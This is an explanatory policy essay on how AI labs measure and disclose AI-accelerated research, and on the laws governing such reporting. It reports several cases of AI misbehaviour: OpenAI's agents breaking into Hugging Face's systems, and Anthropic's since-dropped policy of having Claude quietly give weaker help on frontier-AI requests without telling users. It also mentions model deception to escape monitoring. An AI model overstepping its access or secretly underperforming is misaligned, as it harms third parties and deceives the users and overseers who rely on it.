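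The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, and more chips would allow more experiments even without agents. Changes in requests for technical help may be easier to interpret. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, though it is unclear how much time this saved.

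OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. All six categories grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI measured output by the amount of text. A plan that redirects a team can fit on one page, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines.

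OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded by having an automated classifier review their sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July across task lengths. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the published rates are too high if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

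A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It added data on where researchers spend their time, what they think of AI, and how the cost of agents compares with that of human labour, as well as OpenAI's own version of the capability index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Some researchers were now using $23,000 worth of agents a day. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents do poorly could limit how much the whole research process speeds up, and OpenAI maintains that humans are still central to it.

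OpenAI's September post also includes rare data on what happened when a lab restricted its own research. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra, its newest class of model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it moved work on Astra into more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The computing power allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

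Researchers had largely found other uses for the chips, so the total computing power in use had hardly changed. A rival that heard only that OpenAI had restricted work on its best model might have concluded that the lab's research had slowed sharply.

### Google DeepMind: no speed-up, then a "major factor"

Google DeepMind's October disclosure addressed acceleration more directly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

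This is a clear example of AI's share of the work growing without any visible acceleration. It is also good evidence, because the index measures the models that the research produced, while the other two labs mostly reported on the work that went into their models. But a steady trend doesn't rule out a modest speed-up. The latest slope depends on a few recent models, and when one lands above the trend, the lab has to decide whether it is an exception or the start of a steeper trend.

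A few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper also links it to the lab's faster release schedule.

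Part of the difference may come from how companies define "recursive self-improvement". ABC News reports that some use the term for any feedback from AI into the making of better AI, while others reserve it for AI that does this fully autonomously. The News International describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which fits the looser definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that this kind of self-improvement had been going on for years.

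Both statements could also be true in the same sense. Suppose new ideas have become so much harder to find that the lab's progress would have dropped to 70% of its old pace without AI. If AI made up the missing 30%, it would be a major factor in the lab's gains, but the index would still rise at the same steady rate. Alternatively, the situation may have changed between October and late November. To tell these explanations apart, the lab would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI.

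### Setting the figures side by side

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could work in exactly the same way and still publish figures of 80% and 88%, because they measured different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of lines of code that AI wrote, while Google DeepMind's is the share of code changes in which a person played a part. If an engineer describes a change in two sentences and AI writes all 200 lines of it, the lines add to AI's share under Anthropic's method, and the change counts as one that involved a person under Google DeepMind's.

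Their success rates aren't comparable either. Anthropic counted a session as successful only if nobody had to correct Claude, while OpenAI's main success rates include tasks in which people intervened. A lab could therefore report a higher success rate just by adopting OpenAI's definition.

| | Anthropic (June) | OpenAI (September) | Google DeepMind (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the work | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday | AI wrote most production code |
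| Human involvement | No corrections in 76% of the most open-ended sessions | People stepped in during over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | People steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |
| Effect on research | Staff estimated about four times the output; engineers merged eight times the code | Record number of experiments per experimenter | No significant speed-up in progress |
| Obstacle to comparison | Lines of code and self-estimates are loose guides to research output | Running time and spending measure effort | The index is the lab's own |
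| Part of model progress due to AI | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The bottom row is the most important. All three labs described how much AI does, and two gave reasons to think it makes their staff faster. None estimated how much of the improvement in its models came from AI and how much from extra chips, new staff or people's own better ideas. OpenAI came closest to addressing this when it warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its activity figures.

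The public has even less information about other labs. ABC News quotes Elon Musk, who said in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models. Independent accounts are also scarce. In October, TIME's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a new report on how companies are trying to build self-improving AI as "a rare look" at that work.

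### What METR found with inside access

METR assessed Anthropic after seeing its private data, so what the lab told the public can be compared with what an outsider concluded. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

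METR calculated from figures in Anthropic's private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic had attached an early-warning threshold to this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

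Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the wider assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

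The estimate that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's own figures had been moving in the same direction. Mowshowitz notes that the system cards, or technical documents, released with two of its recent models gave speed-ups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7.

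METR also estimated how much of the current acceleration was due to AI, which none of the labs had published. It guessed perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The 80% refers only to the increase in pace. If Anthropic used to progress at a pace of 1 and now progresses at 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI's total contribution to the new pace would be that 0.7, a little under two-fifths, plus whatever it was already contributing.

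The shortest summaries left out most of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR used a longer baseline period, and its conclusion covered only well-specified tasks.

### What a competitor could and could not learn

Rival labs can learn more from these disclosures than the public can, because they have their own figures for comparison. A lab that logs how long its agents run can look up when it reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday and what its research was like at the time. It can also compare its own researchers' spending with the spending disclosed.

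Some of the details could save a slower competitor some trial and error. It could learn from OpenAI that agents are good at watching training runs and poor at complex inference code, and from Anthropic that it should expect code review to become a bottleneck. None of this would surprise a lab whose staff use similar agents every day.

Published percentages can also reveal more than a lab may have intended. OpenAI did not state how much computing power Astra was using, but its figures for August are enough to estimate it. If Astra's computing power fell by 59.2%, and a 17.2% rise for other models made up for 85% of that fall, the other models must have started with almost three times as much as Astra. Astra was therefore using about a quarter of the computing power in those workloads just before the new restrictions. The result is approximate and covers only part of OpenAI's research, but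 it gives competitors information about how OpenAI divides its chips among its models, which labs usually keep private.

A competitor could not tell from these figures which lab was ahead. Most of them compare a lab with its own past, and a lab that has doubled a slow pace may still be slower than one whose pace has not changed. The index might eventually help, since all three labs now track some version of it. But each lab applies it to unreleased models that the others cannot test, so a difference between two labs' slopes might come from their choice of benchmarks or starting date.

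The disclosures are voluntary, so each lab decides what to measure and when to publish. ABC News reports that Anthropic encouraged its competitors to release similar metrics. OpenAI went further and wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It promised to remain open in the meantime, but reserved the right to protect security and proprietary information.

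The main limitation of the published figures is that they describe the past, while a rival deciding whether to slow down would want forecasts. Anthropic showed METR forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so competitors could not check the published conclusion.

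## Why would a lab hide its progress, or exaggerate it?

Anthropic has to beat other labs and impress investors, recruits and governments. Both what it redacted and what it let METR publish make sense given those pressures, which its rivals largely share.

### What a lab protects by keeping quiet

The most obvious reason for a lab to hide its progress is to keep a lead. Suppose two labs are level and moving at the same pace, and one then doubles its pace without telling anyone. After six months, it has made twelve months of progress at the old pace, while its rival has made six. The lead grows by the difference between their paces, so if the rival had also secretly sped up, to 1.5 times the old pace, the faster lab would be only three months ahead.

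Secrecy delays a rival's response. Suppose two labs are level until one doubles its pace, and the other needs four months to match that pace once it finds out. If the rival finds out immediately, the lead stops growing at four months of progress at the old pace, but if it finds out after six months, the lead reaches ten. Even at double pace, the rival would then need five months to get to where the leader already is.

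Silence becomes more valuable over time if the speed-up is still building. If a lab's pace rises steadily over a year from one to three times that of a rival whose pace stays constant, the lab gains three months on the rival in the first half of the year and nine in the second. A lab that is behind also has a reason to stay silent. If it is six months behind and doubles its pace, it needs six months to catch up, and a warning would let the leader react before then.

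A lab may also want to hide which approach worked. Most research ideas fail, and a rival that knows which one succeeded can skip the others. Even a figure with no details of the method helps rivals. If a lab hears that a competitor has doubled its research pace by using agents, it learns that it's worth giving agents more of its chips, though it still has to work out how to use the agents.

Visible progress can bring government intervention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security without specifying the concern, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's publicity contributed. Other labs could still reasonably conclude that announcing a leap in capabilities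 is risky.

A lab might also hide its progress for fear of lawsuits. If an AI system caused serious harm, published evidence that the lab's research had moved faster than its safety checks would help the people suing it. The damages could be very large. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

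A lab may also hide its progress to avoid theft, since advertising a fast-improving internal system helps foreign intelligence services decide which lab to target. Rivals can also get a lab's knowledge legally, by hiring its staff. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) describes one researcher, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. A lab that reveals which team produced its speed-up shows recruiters whom to approach.

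### How labs have guarded their models

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test GPT-5 shortly before its release. Anthropic called this a "direct violation" of its terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* explains that the terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that its use was "industry standard" and called the decision disappointing.

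Both accounts could be accurate, because the two companies were describing somewhat different things. Anthropic objected to OpenAI's technical staff using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with OpenAI's own models at coding, writing and safety. Only the usage logs could show how much of this was testing and how much was ordinary engineering.

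American Bazaar reports that Anthropic also said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. If OpenAI kept that access, it could no longer speed up its research by using Claude to write code, but it could still measure what Anthropic's released models could do. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic was concealing its progress, though it is good evidence of rivalry.

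A policy from June 2026 came closer to concealment. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which Anthropic wrote that it had limited Claude's help with developing frontier language models. Fable would give less effective help with such requests, without refusing them or telling the user about the limit. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break the company's terms.

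Researchers were outraged, and Anthropic backed away from the policy. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that Anthropic was using the best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. The hidden limits could also have misled anyone trying to measure Anthropic's progress. A rival that tested Fable on AI research tasks might have received deliberately weakened answers and underestimated what Anthropic's own staff could do with it.

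### What researchers expect labs to do

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether labs would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

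According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. But in the main text, ten of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the lab's culture or government intervention. The difference in wording may explain part of the gap. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure because it covers a narrower question.

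Competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews as a reason to keep models internal, and scarce computing power came up in ten. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a lab would do better to use the computing itself than to sell it to customers. A lab short of chips could therefore hide its progress unintentionally, by giving its best model to its own researchers first while outsiders see only a weaker one.

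In ten interviews, participants described the opposite pressure, which comes from the need for revenue and investment. A start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". In three interviews, participants doubted that a lab could keep its advantage even if it tried, since employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other labs make the same discoveries. If they are right, a secret lead would stop growing sooner than the arithmetic implies.

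Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Participants disagreed about whether these would work. Some thought that a more precisely defined limit would have less to do with the actual danger. One lab researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare".

Transparency was more popular than fixed limits, though it is hard to tell by how much. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency, but in the main text five are said to have clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. Their proposals included mandatory reports on the automation of AI research and more visibility into internal deployment, neither of which would necessarily require labs to tell competitors anything.

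The participants' reasons are more useful than the counts, because fewer than one in seven invitees took part, the first author alone devised the categories, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before the labs published their figures in 2026.

### Why labs also talk up their progress

Investors pay for the prospect of self-improving AI. The Information reported in June 2026 that two companies pursuing recursive self-improvement, Recursive Superintelligence and Inherent, had raised $650 million and $50 million respectively. Ricursive, which makes AI tools for designing chips, had raised $300 million earlier in the year.

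Anthropic made a similar pitch in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In a video that Willison transcribed, the company told investors about "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train an equally capable model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, for example, 25 units of computing do the work of 100. Anthropic expects Claude to eventually find multipliers "entirely by itself", so that they arrive faster and faster.

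That is a forecast, and the fourfold multiplier is only an illustration. Investors hear that progress may speed up further progress, but rivals do not learn what Anthropic has discovered or how much it saves. This is close to ideal for a company that wants to impress investors without helping rivals.

Rapid progress also attracts recruits. Some participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the frontier labs, and people who expect AI to transform research have reason to join the lab that seems furthest along. More sceptical participants thought labs tended to over-promise because they answer to investors and not, like academics, to reviewers.

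Political influence is another reward, and labs can gain it even if they are entirely sincere. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Forecasts like this give policymakers a reason to consult the people making them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier".

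In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require, and it had also called for labs to be required to track their progress publicly. A lab can support public tracking while opposing outside audits, because it keeps more control over its figures when it reports them itself than when an auditor checks them.

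Some observers suspect that Anthropic timed its disclosures to suit investors. The Miami Herald wrote that the company's safety message and its growth efforts followed the same calendar. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to sell shares, and three days later it published *When AI builds itself*.

The timing is weak evidence of exaggeration. Anthropic had reported early signs of a speed-up on 7 May, before it submitted the draft, although it was presumably already preparing to go public. In the June essay, it also warned that its most striking figure, the eightfold rise in code per engineer, overstated the gain in productivity. A company that cared only about impressing investors would have left that warning out. But the opening summary in Fortune (2026) gave the eightfold figure without the warning.

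### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Misleading claims about its research can now expose it to lawsuits as well as damage its reputation. Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Investors can sue if the statement is wrong about an important fact or omits one that they needed to avoid being misled. Anti-fraud rules also cover what executives tell investors elsewhere.

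US securities law discourages exaggeration more than silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that saying nothing about a subject does not by itself break the main rule against misleading statements. A company can still be liable for a half-truth, or for omitting something that another rule requires it to disclose. A listed lab therefore runs less risk by never mentioning its pace of research than by claiming without evidence to have doubled it.

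Investors can't assume the regulator has checked the claims either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy.

Anthropic discusses automated research in the filing, including as a risk. Nolan quotes the company's statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code, and reports that they also do more and more of its research. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of future models. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, lists recursive self-improvement among the safety risks.

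Readers can learn little from these warnings about the size of the speed-up. Naming a risk helps protect a company from later lawsuits, so lawyers have reason to name as many as they can. Anthropic's risk factors fill more than 90 pages. The phrase "a large and growing share" is also vaguer than the figure of more than 80% that Anthropic had published in June, and therefore harder to prove wrong.

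Readers disagreed about whether the filing stressed the risks or played them down. Nolan called it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger and made recursive self-improvement its core business plan, claiming that it would otherwise lose to rivals. Both descriptions can be right, since the filing has to attract buyers and also protect the company if they later sue.

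Shareholders may now push Anthropic to move faster, or to appear to. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes a concern that pressure to build better models than competitors will increasingly clash with the company's safety commitments. Ordinary shareholders can't easily replace the management, because a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust elects most of the board. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or reward staff with stock.

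Google's example suggests that a stock market listing does not guarantee clear statements. Google has had public shareholders since 2004, yet Google DeepMind's statements in October and November 2026 gave very different impressions of its research speed-up. The term "recursive self-improvement" is loose enough that a company can give such different impressions without clearly contradicting itself.

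### Selective in both directions

A lab that needs to impress some audiences and reassure others will seldom hide or exaggerate everything. Two of Anthropic's statements, neither of them false, gave opposite impressions of its speed-up. Its eightfold figure for code made the speed-up look larger than it was, and the wording of its public risk report in August made it look smaller than the company's private estimate.

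A lab can mislead by choosing which figures to publish, even if it reports each one accurately. Suppose it has ten equally reliable measures of the same speed-up, each with its own random error. If it publishes only the highest, that figure will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the lowest would be too low by the same amount. A lab would be tempted to show investors the highest figure and regulators the lowest.

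Labs also have reason to publish how much their agents do but not why research got faster, because investors can appreciate the activity and the explanation would be most useful to competitors. This may be why the public has many figures on code, spending and running time, but few on what made research faster.

### Can silence give a lab away?

Once most labs publish, outsiders might learn something from the ones that don't. Imagine five labs whose research has sped up by factors of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. Each lab knows its own figure, can prove it with no downside and wants to look fast. If all five are silent, investors assume the average, 1.5, so the fastest lab publishes to show it is faster than that. The average of the other four is 1.375, so the labs at 1.75 and 1.5 publish too, because both are above it. The lab at 1.25 follows for the same reason, and investors can work out that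 the lab still silent is the slowest. Economists call this argument unravelling.

If the labs wanted to look slow, perhaps to avoid regulation, the same process would run in reverse, with the slowest lab publishing first and the fastest staying silent longest.

In practice, labs have reasons to hide both leads and weaknesses. Suppose the fastest lab hides its lead, the slowest hides its weakness, and the three in the middle publish. Outsiders then know that one silent lab is the fastest and the other the slowest, but not which is which. Their best guess for each is still 1.5, as it was before anyone published.

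The other assumptions don't hold well either. Labs can't yet prove their figures easily, publication may reveal something about their methods, and a lab that publishes nothing may simply not have measured its progress. Of the five frontier companies that Field and colleagues counted, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published measurements. Meta and xAI have not, which could mean that they are slower, are faster or measure less.

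Silence is more informative when it follows a period of openness. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists, who had published many papers on nuclear fission, had stopped, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on an atomic bomb. If OpenAI stopped publishing how long its agents run, competitors might suspect a sudden advance, although a security scare or legal caution could also explain the silence. A lab that foresees this has a reason not to start publishing any figure it may later want to keep secret.

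## What must labs report today, and to whom?

Labs can mostly keep the pace of their research private. The main laws on frontier AI require labs to send governments reports on catastrophic risks and serious incidents, but none requires them to tell competitors how much AI is speeding up their research. Labs exchange some safety information directly under a voluntary agreement. One bill in Congress lists the acceleration of AI research as something to report.

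### California's law and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from control.

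A large developer has to publish a framework describing how it handles these risks, including those from internal use. It also has to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model. But under the law's definition, a lab deploys a model only when it makes the model available to third parties. So a lab could run its research on an unreleased model for a year without publishing a transparency report on it.

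Only one reporting duty covers such a model. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not specify which questions the assessment must address. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the acceleration of AI research, so its summaries would presumably cover the subject. A lab whose framework does not cover automated research could comply without reporting any figures on it.

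Even a candid summary may arrive late. If a lab's research doubles in pace the day after it sends one, then by the time the next is due three months later, the lab will have made as much progress as it used to make in six months. The lab can also choose a different schedule, as long as the schedule is reasonable and the lab tells the Office in writing.

Competitors do not see the internal-use summaries. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027 the Office will give the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents, but the law requires no such report on the summaries. Competitors can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, though a lab may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redaction.

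SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover some statements about the pace of research. If a lab publicly argued that its models were safe because its research had not sped up, while knowing that it had, the state might have a case. As under securities law, a lab takes less legal risk by saying nothing. The ban also doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

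New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's text, including the requirement for summaries of internal-use risk every three months. Labs must send these summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office must agree to any other schedule. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Its annual report, due from 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it protects trade secrets. The office could therefore publish an industry-wide trend in automated research, if the labs' summaries contained enough information to show one.

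Only New York's attorney general can sue under the act, so a rival that suspects a lab of leaving something out can only complain. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the value of a lead in frontier AI.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three share requirements.

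The computing threshold may become a weakness of the California and New York laws. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a lab could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Automated research would speed this up. Labs usually use such gains to build better models, so their largest would probably stay above the threshold, but a smaller model good enough to do research might not. California's Department of Technology must review the definition that sets the threshold every year, but it can only recommend changes.

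### What the Hugging Face incident showed

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI revealed its models' part in it five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). At an August hearing, a California emergency services official testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

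The threshold for reporting is high because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A lab must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it.

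New York's legislators copied these definitions. They gave labs 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline makes no difference if an event falls outside the definitions. Fist and colleagues conclude that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose what happened.

A speed-up in research is even further from meeting the definition of an incident. If a lab's research became ten times faster and nobody was hurt, the lab would have no incident to report. The state would learn of the speed-up only if the lab mentioned it in its own assessment of internal risk.

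OpenAI responded to the incident by asking California to toughen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, added that labs should have to notify the affected organisation promptly in writing. If that organisation were a competitor, it would learn that a model had broken into its systems, but little about how quickly the lab was building its next model.

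An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its head start by hindering competitors. That is possible, since compliance costs burden smaller companies more. But this objection is weaker for reporting than for other safety rules, because a lab that already measures its own progress can send the results to a regulator fairly cheaply.

California has kept adding to its AI rules. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Nine days later he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024 (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI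 hacks*, 2026). Supporters of SB 53 acknowledge that automated research remains a gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice, lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to respond to.

### Europe's incident reports

OpenAI also told European regulators about the Hugging Face incident, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Labs that sign it send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model when they release it.

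OpenAI may have reported to Brussels out of caution, so its report does not prove that the EU AI Act required one. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, so it is arguable whether a lab must report an incident involving an unreleased model. Most automated research also happens before release, so the Act may not reveal much about it. The AI Office must also protect trade secrets, so a European rival would learn no more from these reports than an American one.

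### What labs already tell one another

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part, but xAI does not.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement, under which members can tell one another about weak points in their models, such as prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They can also share warnings about attempts to break into models or tamper with them, and information about "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could do great damage across society. The Forum's examples are model autonomy, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction.

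The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that by February 2026 its members had exchanged security flaws, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve good or harmful ends. The Forum considers this a success but gives no examples that an outsider could check. It does not list figures on the pace of research among the things members shared.

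Whether labs could report findings about automated research depends on how members read "capabilities of concern". A lab that found its model could run a research project for weeks without supervision could reasonably report this as a form of model autonomy. The finding is about what a model can do, and a rival with a similar model would want to test for the same ability. A finding that the lab's research is going twice as fast as last year fits less well, because it describes the company, and the speed-up might owe as much to new chips as to any model. Members could agree to broaden the category to include it, but they are not obliged to.

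The agreement's safeguards would limit what a rival could do with such a figure. Legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum says recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as testing models, planning for incidents or writing internal safety policies. A lab could therefore respond to a rival's speed-up by tightening oversight of its own agents, but it would not be allowed to use the figure to decide how many chips to give them. That rule works well for a software flaw, which a security team can fix without telling anyone else. It would be much harder to apply to a rival's pace, because executives who know the figure can't forget it when they plan their own research.

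The Forum also opposes mixing voluntary sharing with compulsory reporting. It expects companies to share less if telling another lab about a problem could oblige them to report it to a regulator. Its members have an interest in keeping the arrangement voluntary, but the concern is plausible. A duty to disclose the pace of research would therefore probably need its own channel, so that labs don't stop warning one another about security flaws.

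### The bills before Congress

Fist and colleagues recount that in January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over industry for national defence, to privately gather information about frontier AI development. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, but never finalised it.

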